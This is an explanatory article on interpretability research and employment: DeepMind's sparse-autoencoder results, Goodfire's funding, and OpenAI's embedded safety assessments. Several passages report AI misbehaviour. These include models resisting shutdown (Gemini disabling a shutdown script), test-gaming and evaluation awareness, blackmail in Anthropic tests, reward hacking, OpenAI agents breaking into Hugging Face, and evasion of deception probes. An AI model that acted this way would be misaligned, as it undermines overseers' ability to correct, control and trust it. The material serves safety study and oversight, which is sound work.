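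They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and similar data. It scored over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test, which means it misordered fewer than one pair in a thousand.

A probe that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training data. Using five features closed most of the gap, and a probe with about 20 fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts. On new kinds of prompts, though, it did clearly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

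The team wondered whether the comparison was unfair, because it had trained its existing autoencoders on ordinary text, while harmful intent mostly comes up in conversations with chatbots. Training them further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Training new autoencoders from scratch on chat data did no better.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. If the reconstructions keep all the relevant information, this probe should do as well as one trained on the original activations. The table shows how much worse it did.

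| Autoencoder | Loss on training data | Loss on similar data | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Assuming that these losses are in AUROC, the original autoencoder lowered the probe's score on new data from about 0.999 to 0.95, which means the probe misordered one in twenty pairs of positive and negative examples instead of one in a thousand. The loss on familiar data was too small to notice. A team that tested its autoencoders only on familiar data could easily have concluded that they lost nothing important.

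The autoencoders did help in one way. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, which led the researchers to see that only the harmless collection contained questions. They cleaned the data, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the prompts. The cleaning helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed. But the episode also shows a flaw in the original idea, because an autoencoder can have a clear feature for question marks, and a method that picks the most useful features from the training data will pick it.

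### What the team gave up

The announcement also includes some of the autoencoder research that the team was about to stop. One problem was that some features were active on a large share of all tokens and seemed to have no clear meaning. The usual way of scoring a dictionary hides this problem because it counts every feature equally. In a dictionary of ten features, for example, nine might be easy to explain and active on 0.1% of tokens each, while the tenth is active on half of all tokens and nobody can explain it. The share of interpretable features would be 90%, but it would be under 2% if each feature were weighted by how often it is active.

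The training penalty caused part of the problem, because it counted only the average number of active features. A dictionary of 100 features that are each active on 2% of tokens averages two active features per token, and so does one in which two features are always active and the other 98 never are. The team added a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. With the threshold at 10%, this raises the first dictionary's penalty from 2 to 2.4 and the second's from 2 to 22. The change largely removed the overactive features and made the autoencoders only slightly worse at rebuilding activations. But the researchers couldn't tell whether it was an improvement. The overactive features might have had a meaning that nobody had worked out, or the new penalty might have split each one into several that were just as obscure.

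The team advised the field to do much less work aimed only at making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, which someone could spend years becoming good at. It recommended studying why autoencoders fail at practical tasks, and also saw a use for autoencoders of acceptable quality that need less compute.

Smith and colleagues call the failed test disheartening, but say that it would not have been enough by itself to cause the decision. Others had recently reported failures when using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget material, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour. Autoencoders had succeeded mostly on narrow or artificial tasks, and the team thought that good uses would not be so hard to find if they were a big step forward. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

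*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic of the other studies, compared autoencoder probes with simpler methods on many datasets. The autoencoder probes won only rarely, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, say that autoencoders kept looking promising, but the advantage disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare them with. The study supports Google DeepMind's result, but it isn't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, worked on both. An Anthropic group testing detectors for biological misuse found a slight advantage for autoencoders.

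The team stopped prioritising basic research on how to understand and improve sparse autoencoders "for the moment", but kept them as a tool, particularly for investigating strange behaviour that nobody can explain. It said it might return to the research if somebody made real progress on the main problems. In the meantime, it planned to compare two versions of a model to find what changed between them, study models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before they answer.

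### Whether the test was fair

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into concepts might not produce better detectors, because that depends on whether a detector generalises better when it uses only a few concepts. Marks thought this idea was plausible but had never had strong arguments behind it, and that its failure was only weak evidence against autoencoders. Nanda replied that several failures had changed his mind, not just this one, and that his team disagreed about how much weight to give it. He would have accepted an autoencoder probe that came close to the linear one, but the size of the gap suggested that the dictionary was missing the right concepts.

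Smith and colleagues had been almost as cautious. They listed several possible explanations, including that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts. A commenter on the announcement similarly suggested that the model's concept of harm may overlap with the human one without matching it, and that the autoencoder may have found the model's version. A linear probe trained on human labels would then always look better on a test of human labels.

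The commenter suggested testing whether the features predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request. That would be a fairer test of whether autoencoders reveal how a model works, but a company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector that matches the company's definition of harm.

Marks also argued that a linear probe used only to sort prompts doesn't count as interpretability, because it explains nothing about the model. He concluded that if such probes beat autoencoders, interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. An employer who accepts this might replace an autoencoder specialist with an ordinary machine learning engineer, since fitting a linear probe is a standard exercise.

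### Amodei's target for 2027

Four weeks after the announcement, in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can steer it, partly by choosing the order in which they build things. He wants interpretability to arrive before AI systems become much more powerful. He argues that the way companies train AI could produce systems that deceive people and seek power, and that there is no solid real-world evidence of this partly because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

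In a passage that the blogger Reece (2025) quotes, Amodei compares the field's aim to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal what happens inside a model. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*.

A scan that fully reveals a model's workings would need something close to complete reverse engineering, but Amodei's target of detecting most problems might not. Google DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly without explaining how the model works. But researchers need examples of a problem to train a probe for it, and they have none for problems nobody has thought of. Autoencoders don't need such examples, which is why both Nanda and Marks still saw a use for them in discovery. If Amodei's target includes unexpected problems, Anthropic has a reason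 to keep funding such tools.

Amodei runs a company that sells AI and presents itself as careful, so he has an interest in saying that the problem is urgent and that his company is working on it. But Anthropic did put its researchers' time into the method that Google DeepMind was moving away from. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work uses transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, rather than reconstructing activations, so its features describe a step of the computation. Researchers used a version that spans several layers to show that a model plans ahead. Google DeepMind had said in its announcement that it expected transcoders to disappoint as well.

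### The December 2025 statement

After it stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders, Nanda's team also changed the purpose of its work at the start of December 2025. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it has given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now practises pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing work by whether it solves a measurable safety problem and using the simplest method that works.

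One reason is that models have changed, so researchers can now study deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested in real systems. A few years earlier, these were mostly theoretical concerns. Another reason is disappointment with existing techniques, which struggle with models that reason at length and use tools. The team thinks that complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach, and that the error in autoencoders' reconstructions shows no sign of going away. Finally, the team takes seriously the possibility that AI as capable as people in all areas will arrive within two to five years, and wants research that will be useful by then.

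The team blames part of its slow progress on how it measured success. It spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, but says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned little about whether they could make any given activation readable, its original reason for studying them. It could show that a new design reconstructed activations more accurately, but could not say how accurate the reconstruction needed to be.

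Its remedy is the *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that shows whether researchers are getting closer to a goal they can't yet test directly. The main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

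Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by changing the model's activations. They computed the difference between its activations on two prompts, only one of which looked like a test. If three activations were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 on the test prompt and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 on the other, the difference would be 0.6, 0 and 0.1. This list of differences is a *steering vector*. Subtracting it while the model was running reduced the model's awareness of being tested and raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

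The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the proxy task is to do this with a current model. Sparse autoencoders did not beat a vector made from a single pair of prompts, although the Google DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier. The team acknowledges that the vector might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the blackmail instead of uncovering it. The team doesn't think this happened, but anyone who uses the method has to check.

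A proxy task can also test an explanation. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, studied what a model learns from training to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with the version before that training and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders. The earlier version could continue sensibly from "Wait" when given the word, which suggested that it could already reconsider but did not do so at the right points. To test this, they had the earlier version write the answer and used the reasoning model only to determine when to reconsider. The combination recovered a large part of the reasoning model's performance.

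Proxy tasks can mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". Such a detector could get full marks on a test and miss every lie that mattered. One of the team's favourite studies had a similar weakness. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find it, but the colleagues also had the training data, and some could find the goal with a clever text search.

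The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. It did this when its own Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning showed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or obey, although its behaviour looked like self-protection. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied, and they stopped there without examining its activations. The explanation may not cover every model, because Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

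### What happened to the jobs

Neither announcement mentions job cuts or gives the size of the team. Both describe existing staff taking up different work, and the author lists fit this. Google DeepMind's first progress update, in spring 2024, had seven authors, and six of them were among the eight people who wrote the March 2025 announcement. The people who had made scaling autoencoders their goal were largely the ones who decided to stop, and they were still working together in March 2025. The lists leave out anyone who wasn't an author and don't show what happened to the team afterwards.

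Recruitment had already started to change. In *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the Google DeepMind team's posts, the entry just before the March 2025 announcement is a notice that the company's safety and alignment team was hiring for applied interpretability. The December statement defines this as work on a real present-day task, such as monitoring users for misuse. Someone who applied in early 2025 on the basis of work improving autoencoder training might therefore have found that the job involved different research.

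Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team kept its name after the change of direction. The name appears on *Gemma Scope* (July 2024), which released a large collection of autoencoders to the public, and on *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025). The researchers usually write "mechanistic interpretability team", and in the December statement they say that they don't particularly care what it is called. They also say that their work is now broader than mechanistic interpretability, since it includes explaining models without looking inside them and changing activations without explaining anything.

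The second Gemma Scope, a larger project than the first, is the best evidence that autoencoder skills kept some of their value. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it includes autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, as well as transcoders and tools that cover several layers at once. Each autoencoder also has a version with extra training for chat models, as the team had recommended in March after its experiments on harmful requests. Google DeepMind therefore still needed people who could train autoencoders on a large scale nine months after it had stopped prioritising research on them. But those people were building a tool for others, and a company might need fewer of them once the tool existed.

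The statement's most encouraging claim for job seekers is that interpretability researchers are good at other safety work. The team says they bring experience with a model's internals, persistence in explaining one odd behaviour, the habit of testing several hypotheses, skill at noticing what matters in particular examples, and tools that turn up things nobody was looking for. It thinks they would often do better than most researchers who build commercial models, who rarely ask what is happening inside them.

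The examples support this unevenly. The Sonnet 4.5 project needed people who could find and change the right activations, and it was urgent enough for a company to want them on staff. The shutdown project needed careful reasoning and a prompt. The team admits that a scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability, so although the skills may well transfer, a former autoencoder specialist applying for work like the shutdown project would compete with psychologists, software testers and other safety researchers.

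The team also had reasons to find the claim attractive, since its own members' skills had to transfer. It raises the suspicion that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, but denies this, saying that it has a lot of freedom and that people outside the AI companies had argued for the same approach earlier. Several of the critics it thanks, including Ryan Greenblatt, were outside those companies and had done so. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk from the same week, also justifies the change by safety and not by products.

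### The defence of ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving his personal opinion. His first argument for ambitious interpretability is about debugging. A programmer with a faulty program can print out a few values at a time and guess at the cause, or can use a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing and often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a full understanding of a model would help in the way a debugger does, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they do when a model may be hiding its intentions.

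His second argument is that future AI will look very different from today's models. Researchers need to know why a safety method works, not just that it worked last time, to have some idea of when it will stop working.

Gao also answers the complaint that ambitious work gives no feedback. Tests such as Redwood's causal scrubbing can measure how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, which he considers good news because it leaves plenty of room to measure progress. An employer might instead see the zero scores as a bad sign.

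Gao has results to show. Redwood's explanation of the Mary and John sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the model's ordinary neurons. OpenAI recently explained behaviours of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. To check such an explanation, the researchers replace everything else in the model with its average value over ordinary training text and see whether the model can still do the task. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained special models with very few connections, whereas Redwood had to explain an existing model. Gao expects the method to extend to existing models, and suggests an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, as the next big goal.

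One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is a sensible goal, because a model contains too much detail about the world for any person to grasp. Even to answer one particular question about the model, a person would have to rule out hidden mechanisms elsewhere that would change the answer. And if a good approximate answer is enough, the commenter finds it hard to see how the work differs from pragmatic interpretability. Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible, but defends pursuing it as a large bet with a large payoff.

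Another commenter gave a better reason to continue the bet. If a company uses a probe to detect deception and then trains its model until the probe stops responding, it may have removed the deception, or it may have taught the model to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Every method that finds a signal and then optimises against it has this problem. Someone who understood the underlying mechanism would have a better chance of telling the two outcomes apart. The commenter didn't expect quick results, and thought a research programme was promising if it could lead somewhere in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years is about as long as Google DeepMind is willing to wait for any of its work to produce results.

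Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah continued an argument they had joined in 2023 in replies under Google DeepMind's statement. Ngo thought that the team's practice of choosing projects by their expected effect on safety leads people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the consequences of their theories, least of all before they had thought of them. Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, and that most people don't believe avoiding an AI disaster requires first working out the principles of intelligence. David Bau, a professor who studies interpretability, wrote a separate reply called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

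The strongest evidence for curiosity-driven research is in Google DeepMind's own statement. In it, Google DeepMind praises a steering result from Lindsey's five-person team, which doesn't work the way the company recommends. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful at the end of a project but not during it. In one project, his team spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, with no clear goal, before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Google DeepMind advises researchers to check after about two weeks whether a line of work is making progress. It attributes Lindsey's success to his team's good judgement and its early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find, and warns that most readers have neither. If so, open-ended research is safest inside the few companies that build the most advanced models.

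*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao later that month, argues that each side is right about something important and misses something else. Members of Google DeepMind's team disagreed about how much undirected research the field needs, but agreed that some of it should continue. Their advice was about what one more researcher should do, and they admitted that it was hard to tell how many people were actually working on complete reverse engineering.

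The disagreement helped people with specialist skills because the large companies weren't all looking for the same thing. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind wanted researchers who would solve a safety problem with whatever method worked, OpenAI had people trying to explain small models completely, and Anthropic was doing some of both.

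## Goodfire, Transluce and other independent employers

Interpretability specialists can also apply to smaller organisations that study other people's models. These employers depend on outside funding, which could be withdrawn. Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, raised $207 million from investors in the 18 months to February 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, cannot raise money by selling shares. In November 2026 both agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire a few months earlier.

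### Goodfire's three funding rounds

In August 2024, Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. It said it would spend the money on its technology and on hiring more engineers and researchers. Two of its three founders came from the recruiting start-up RippleMatch, which Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, had founded and where Dan Balsam had been the founding engineer. The third, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose, in this case understanding advanced AI.

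Goodfire's founders planned to sell tools that would show software developers why a model misbehaved and let them correct it. A business with a faulty chatbot can rewrite the prompt until the answers improve, or pay to retrain the model. Goodfire proposed to edit the model's internals directly, which it compared to brain surgery. As evidence of a market, it cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. Many businesses might still prefer to rewrite the prompt, which is all that Google DeepMind's researchers needed to do when Gemini disabled its shutdown script.

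| | Seed, August 2024 | Series A, April 2025 | Series B, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $7 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Lead investor | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures | B Capital |
| Main product | Tools for debugging and editing models | Ember, a platform that gives access to a model's internals | A "model design environment" for training, monitoring and studying models |
| Plans for staff | More engineers and researchers | More research, some of it with AI developers | Rapid growth, with more work on training |

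Existing investors led both of Goodfire's later rounds. Menlo, which led the Series A, had invested in the seed round, and B Capital, which led the Series B, had invested in the Series A. Lightspeed, Menlo and South Park Commons invested in all three rounds. It counts in Goodfire's favour that firms that knew it well chose to invest more. But they also had earlier stakes to protect, so their money is weaker evidence of demand than a large investment led by a new investor would be.

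Goodfire's Series A closed a few weeks after Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists sparse autoencoders among the advances the company's researchers pioneered, and Goodfire had used them in its early work on the Llama 3 models. The investors may not have had time to react to the results, since a round of this size usually takes weeks or months to negotiate.

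Goodfire had a reason to keep using autoencoders. One of its first partners, the Arc Institute, wanted to know what its DNA model, Evo 2, had learned, and Nanda and Marks still saw a use for autoencoders in this kind of discovery. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, said Goodfire's tools had extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2, though a partner's praise in a funding announcement is weak evidence.

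Anthropic joined Goodfire's Series A, and Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising a report by The Information, said Anthropic invested $1 million, its first direct investment in another start-up. That was 2% of the round. The money would pay for very few researchers, but having a leading AI company as an investor probably helped Goodfire attract customers and applicants. Anthropic isn't among the investors Goodfire named for the Series B, although that list ends with "and others".

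### From a debugging tool to a way of training models

By February 2026 Goodfire's business had broadened. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company describes two main uses for its platform. One is shaping a model's behaviour during and after training. The other is scientific discovery, in which researchers study a model trained on scientific data to find out what it has learned that people don't know.

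Goodfire's example of shaping behaviour is an experiment that halved a language model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as true. The researchers used interpretability to guide reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. A commenter on Leo Gao's post had warned about training a model against a detector, so a customer would want a separate check that the answers had become more accurate.

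Prima Mente built a model of epigenetic data, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Goodfire examined the model and identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. Doctors would need to know how well the biomarkers work in new patients before using them.

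In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data, described another project, on preference training. In this kind of training, a developer shows a model pairs of answers and marks which one is better. If the better answers are also more flattering, for example, the model may learn to flatter. Goodfire used Ai2's open data and tools to predict how training would change a model, trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test corrections that kept the improvements. Someone who does this work needs to understand training data at least as well as activations.

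The products changed along with the research. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes, causal analysis and data attribution (tracing behaviour to training examples) beside sparse autoencoders. It also lists Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments for customers. An autoencoder specialist Goodfire hired in 2024 may therefore have had to learn several other methods within two years, much as researchers at Google DeepMind did.

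It is hard to tell from Goodfire's funding announcements which specialists it wants. In 2024 it asked for "agentic, mission-driven, kind, and thoughtful" people, and in 2026 it used almost the same description. Its existing staff are a better guide. According to Goodfire, they include early members of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, engineers who built large systems at companies such as Palantir, and professors on leave. The professors take less risk than the other recruits, since their universities may still have posts for them if the company fails.

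None of the three funding announcements includes a revenue figure. Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute as partners, but a partner may pay a lot, a little or nothing. In February 2026 it was taking on only "a few select design partners" for custom models, which suggests that each project takes a lot of its staff's time. If so, Goodfire has to hire as it gains customers. Selling finished software could let it add customers with few extra researchers, and Silico may be an attempt to do that.

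### Apollo Research's interpretability staff

The interpretability staff of Apollo Research reportedly moved to Goodfire in 2025. Their earlier work had been fairly theoretical. At the end of May 2024, Apollo Research (2024) listed three papers by the team. One was on a better way to train sparse autoencoders, another proposed a framework for interpretability based on the loss landscape (how a network's error changes with its weights), and the third tested that framework. Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo had relied on related mathematics in his 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël.

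The two organisations' later work fits the report. In June 2025 Goodfire published "Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition", a post on a subject close to the one Apollo's team had worked on. Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into simple parts, whereas a sparse autoencoder divides its activations. Apollo's more recent research with OpenAI is mostly about behaviour, such as how models act when they know they are being watched. This evidence is indirect, because Goodfire could have taken up the subject without hiring anyone from Apollo.

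If the report is right, the researchers could change employer without giving up their specialism. The field had one fewer employer but about as many posts as before. The timing was lucky because Goodfire had just raised $50 million. Researchers leaving a similar team in a year when investors were cautious might have had to retrain.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While OpenAI's staff were working out why, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家 adds that a senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its value in February, or making some other commercial arrangement.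 The story came from unnamed people with knowledge of the talks.

The two sides did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. They may be right, but they took a risk, because someone who invested at the February price could have made about four times their money in well under a year and must now wait for Goodfire to earn that value from customers or find another buyer.

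Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata, who has argued that neurons are easier to read than most researchers thought, used to work at OpenAI. He praised Goodfire as an outside expert in its 2024 seed announcement and later joined the company. OpenAI would thus have spent part of its $5 billion on rehiring a former researcher.

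A sale to OpenAI would probably have freed Goodfire's staff from worrying about the next funding round. Goodfire might also have lost its other customers, since a rival AI company would be unlikely to let OpenAI employees examine its unreleased models. Job seekers would have had one fewer employer to apply to, and OpenAI would have chosen the combined team's methods to suit its own priorities.

### Four organisations inside OpenAI

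OpenAI settled for a smaller arrangement with Goodfire and made similar agreements with three other organisations. It announced them on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, whereas an outside tester usually gets a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a test of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

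Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training or safeguards meant to control it or its successors. They want to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use inside OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice a model reasoning about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model acts as its developers intend.

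Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to watch models while OpenAI trains them, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. IT之家 reports that they will have access to internal signals from the training runs, and calls the work model forensics. For example, suppose OpenAI is rewarding a model for writing code that passes tests, and the model begins to write code that recognises the tests and does nothing useful otherwise. A monitor that reads the model's output might catch this only after many examples. Goodfire's researchers could compare the model's activations before and after the change, look for a feature that became active at that point, and check whether suppressing it stops the cheating. Because training keeps changing the weights, a detector that works on one version of the model may fail on a later one.

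Researchers could get some of this information more easily by reading the model's written reasoning, but that method may be getting worse. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' design so that they can think for longer before writing each word of their reasoning. The written text then records less of the thinking. If other companies do the same, they will have more use for people who can read activations, and the simplest methods that pragmatic interpretability recommends will solve fewer problems.

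### What critics say about the terms

In September 2026 Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Most of the criticism of these agreements is that they provide much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to have real permission to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

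OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has also given assessors more access than outside testers normally get, including to unreleased models for at least Apollo and Transluce. But Apollo, one of the assessors, has also raised doubts. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a conclusion about whether the models can act against users.

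Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also criticised the terms. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. All three think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already made his promise publicly.

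Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since Goodfire promises "deep access" without defining it. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The blogger thezvi says Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the results, although Goodfire will publish some of them. He is still glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

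Thezvi's description seems fair. An inspector has to be willing to publish bad news about the company it inspects, and Goodfire hopes to sell its services to OpenAI and its competitors. Anthropic, one of those competitors, owns a small share of Goodfire. Contractors can do useful safety work under these conditions, but the public should probably rely on the other three for a verdict on OpenAI's models. The contract matters more to a job seeker than the label, because an AI company that pays for this help once may pay again.

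The assessments will create few posts by themselves. Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two years of full-time work for one person, and they may well be existing staff. The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack was smaller still. Three outside researchers spent six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or incomplete, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three. That is a reason to hire larger teams, though an employer could also take it as a reason to improve the agents.

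### Transluce

Transluce is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American legal form for a charity, whereas Goodfire is a venture-funded company. The two are sometimes grouped together because both promote their work as making AI understandable. Transluce can't have owners who share its profits, so investors can't buy a stake in it. It can take donations and grants, and it can charge for services as long as the money goes back into its work.

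Transluce describes its mission in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as advancing public understanding and oversight of how AI models behave. It investigates incidents, designs tests for problems such as manipulation and risks to children, trains models that help people oversee other models, and offers a tool called Docent for analysing what AI agents did. Only part of this work is interpretability in the strict sense. A researcher who uses Docent to read thousands of an agent's actions is studying behaviour and may never look at an activation. Someone who wants to reverse-engineer networks therefore has reason to read Transluce's job adverts closely.

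From early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices reading the company's alignment tests, the results and the models' unedited written reasoning. They will look for gaps, such as a kind of deception that no test covers. They also have permission to run some of their own tests on the models they can use. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish findings about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce will give the full version to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public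 when a restriction has affected its conclusions.

Transluce has to pay the staff who assess OpenAI with money from donations, grants or other customers, so its income doesn't depend on its verdict. A for-profit company would find this harder to arrange.

### Posts that depend on grants

Philanthropic grants pay for interpretability work at nonprofit laboratories and universities that have no product to sell, usually through fixed-term posts. Suppose a foundation gives a laboratory $600,000 for a two-year project. If each researcher costs $150,000 a year in salary, taxes and equipment, the laboratory can hire two people. They publish their main results after about 18 months, when they also need to start looking for other jobs because the foundation may not have decided whether to renew the grant. The laboratory would spend $300,000 a year on both researchers, which is less than Anthropic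 advertised in pay for one interpretability manager.

A grant can still be the better choice for some work. A donor doesn't need a return within a few years and can fund research that benefits the public but that nobody would buy, such as Transluce's report on OpenAI's tests. However, the donor can also change its mind for reasons unrelated to the research, such as deciding that AI policy is more urgent. The two researchers would then lose their jobs however good their results were.

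### If the money stopped

If investors stopped funding Goodfire, the effects would be gradual. If it spent $60 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the $150 million from its Series B would last two and a half years. Its managers would probably stop hiring long before the money ran out, and would then move people to projects that customers pay for. Basic research would be most at risk of cuts. Goodfire says it is still committed to that research, and its public benefit status allows the directors to weigh its mission against profit, but it would still need money for salaries.

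Losing customers would probably affect Goodfire's staff sooner than the lost revenue alone would suggest, because investors are paying for the prospect of future sales. Which jobs were affected would depend on which customers left. If hospitals and biology institutes lost interest, Goodfire would need fewer people to work on models of DNA, but an AI company might still want its help with training. The methods overlap, so some of the DNA researchers could move to that work, though the biologists among them would find it harder.

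AI companies are Goodfire's customers and might acquire it, and one of them is an investor. They can also do the work themselves, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability researchers. If OpenAI ended its agreement because it had built a similar team, many of the jobs would move to OpenAI. If it ended the agreement because it no longer thought interpretability useful, other developers might reach the same conclusion, and Goodfire would then lose both its contracts and the chance of being acquired. Goodfire's plan to sell to several developers therefore protects its staff if one company loses interest in interpretability, but not if developers in general do.

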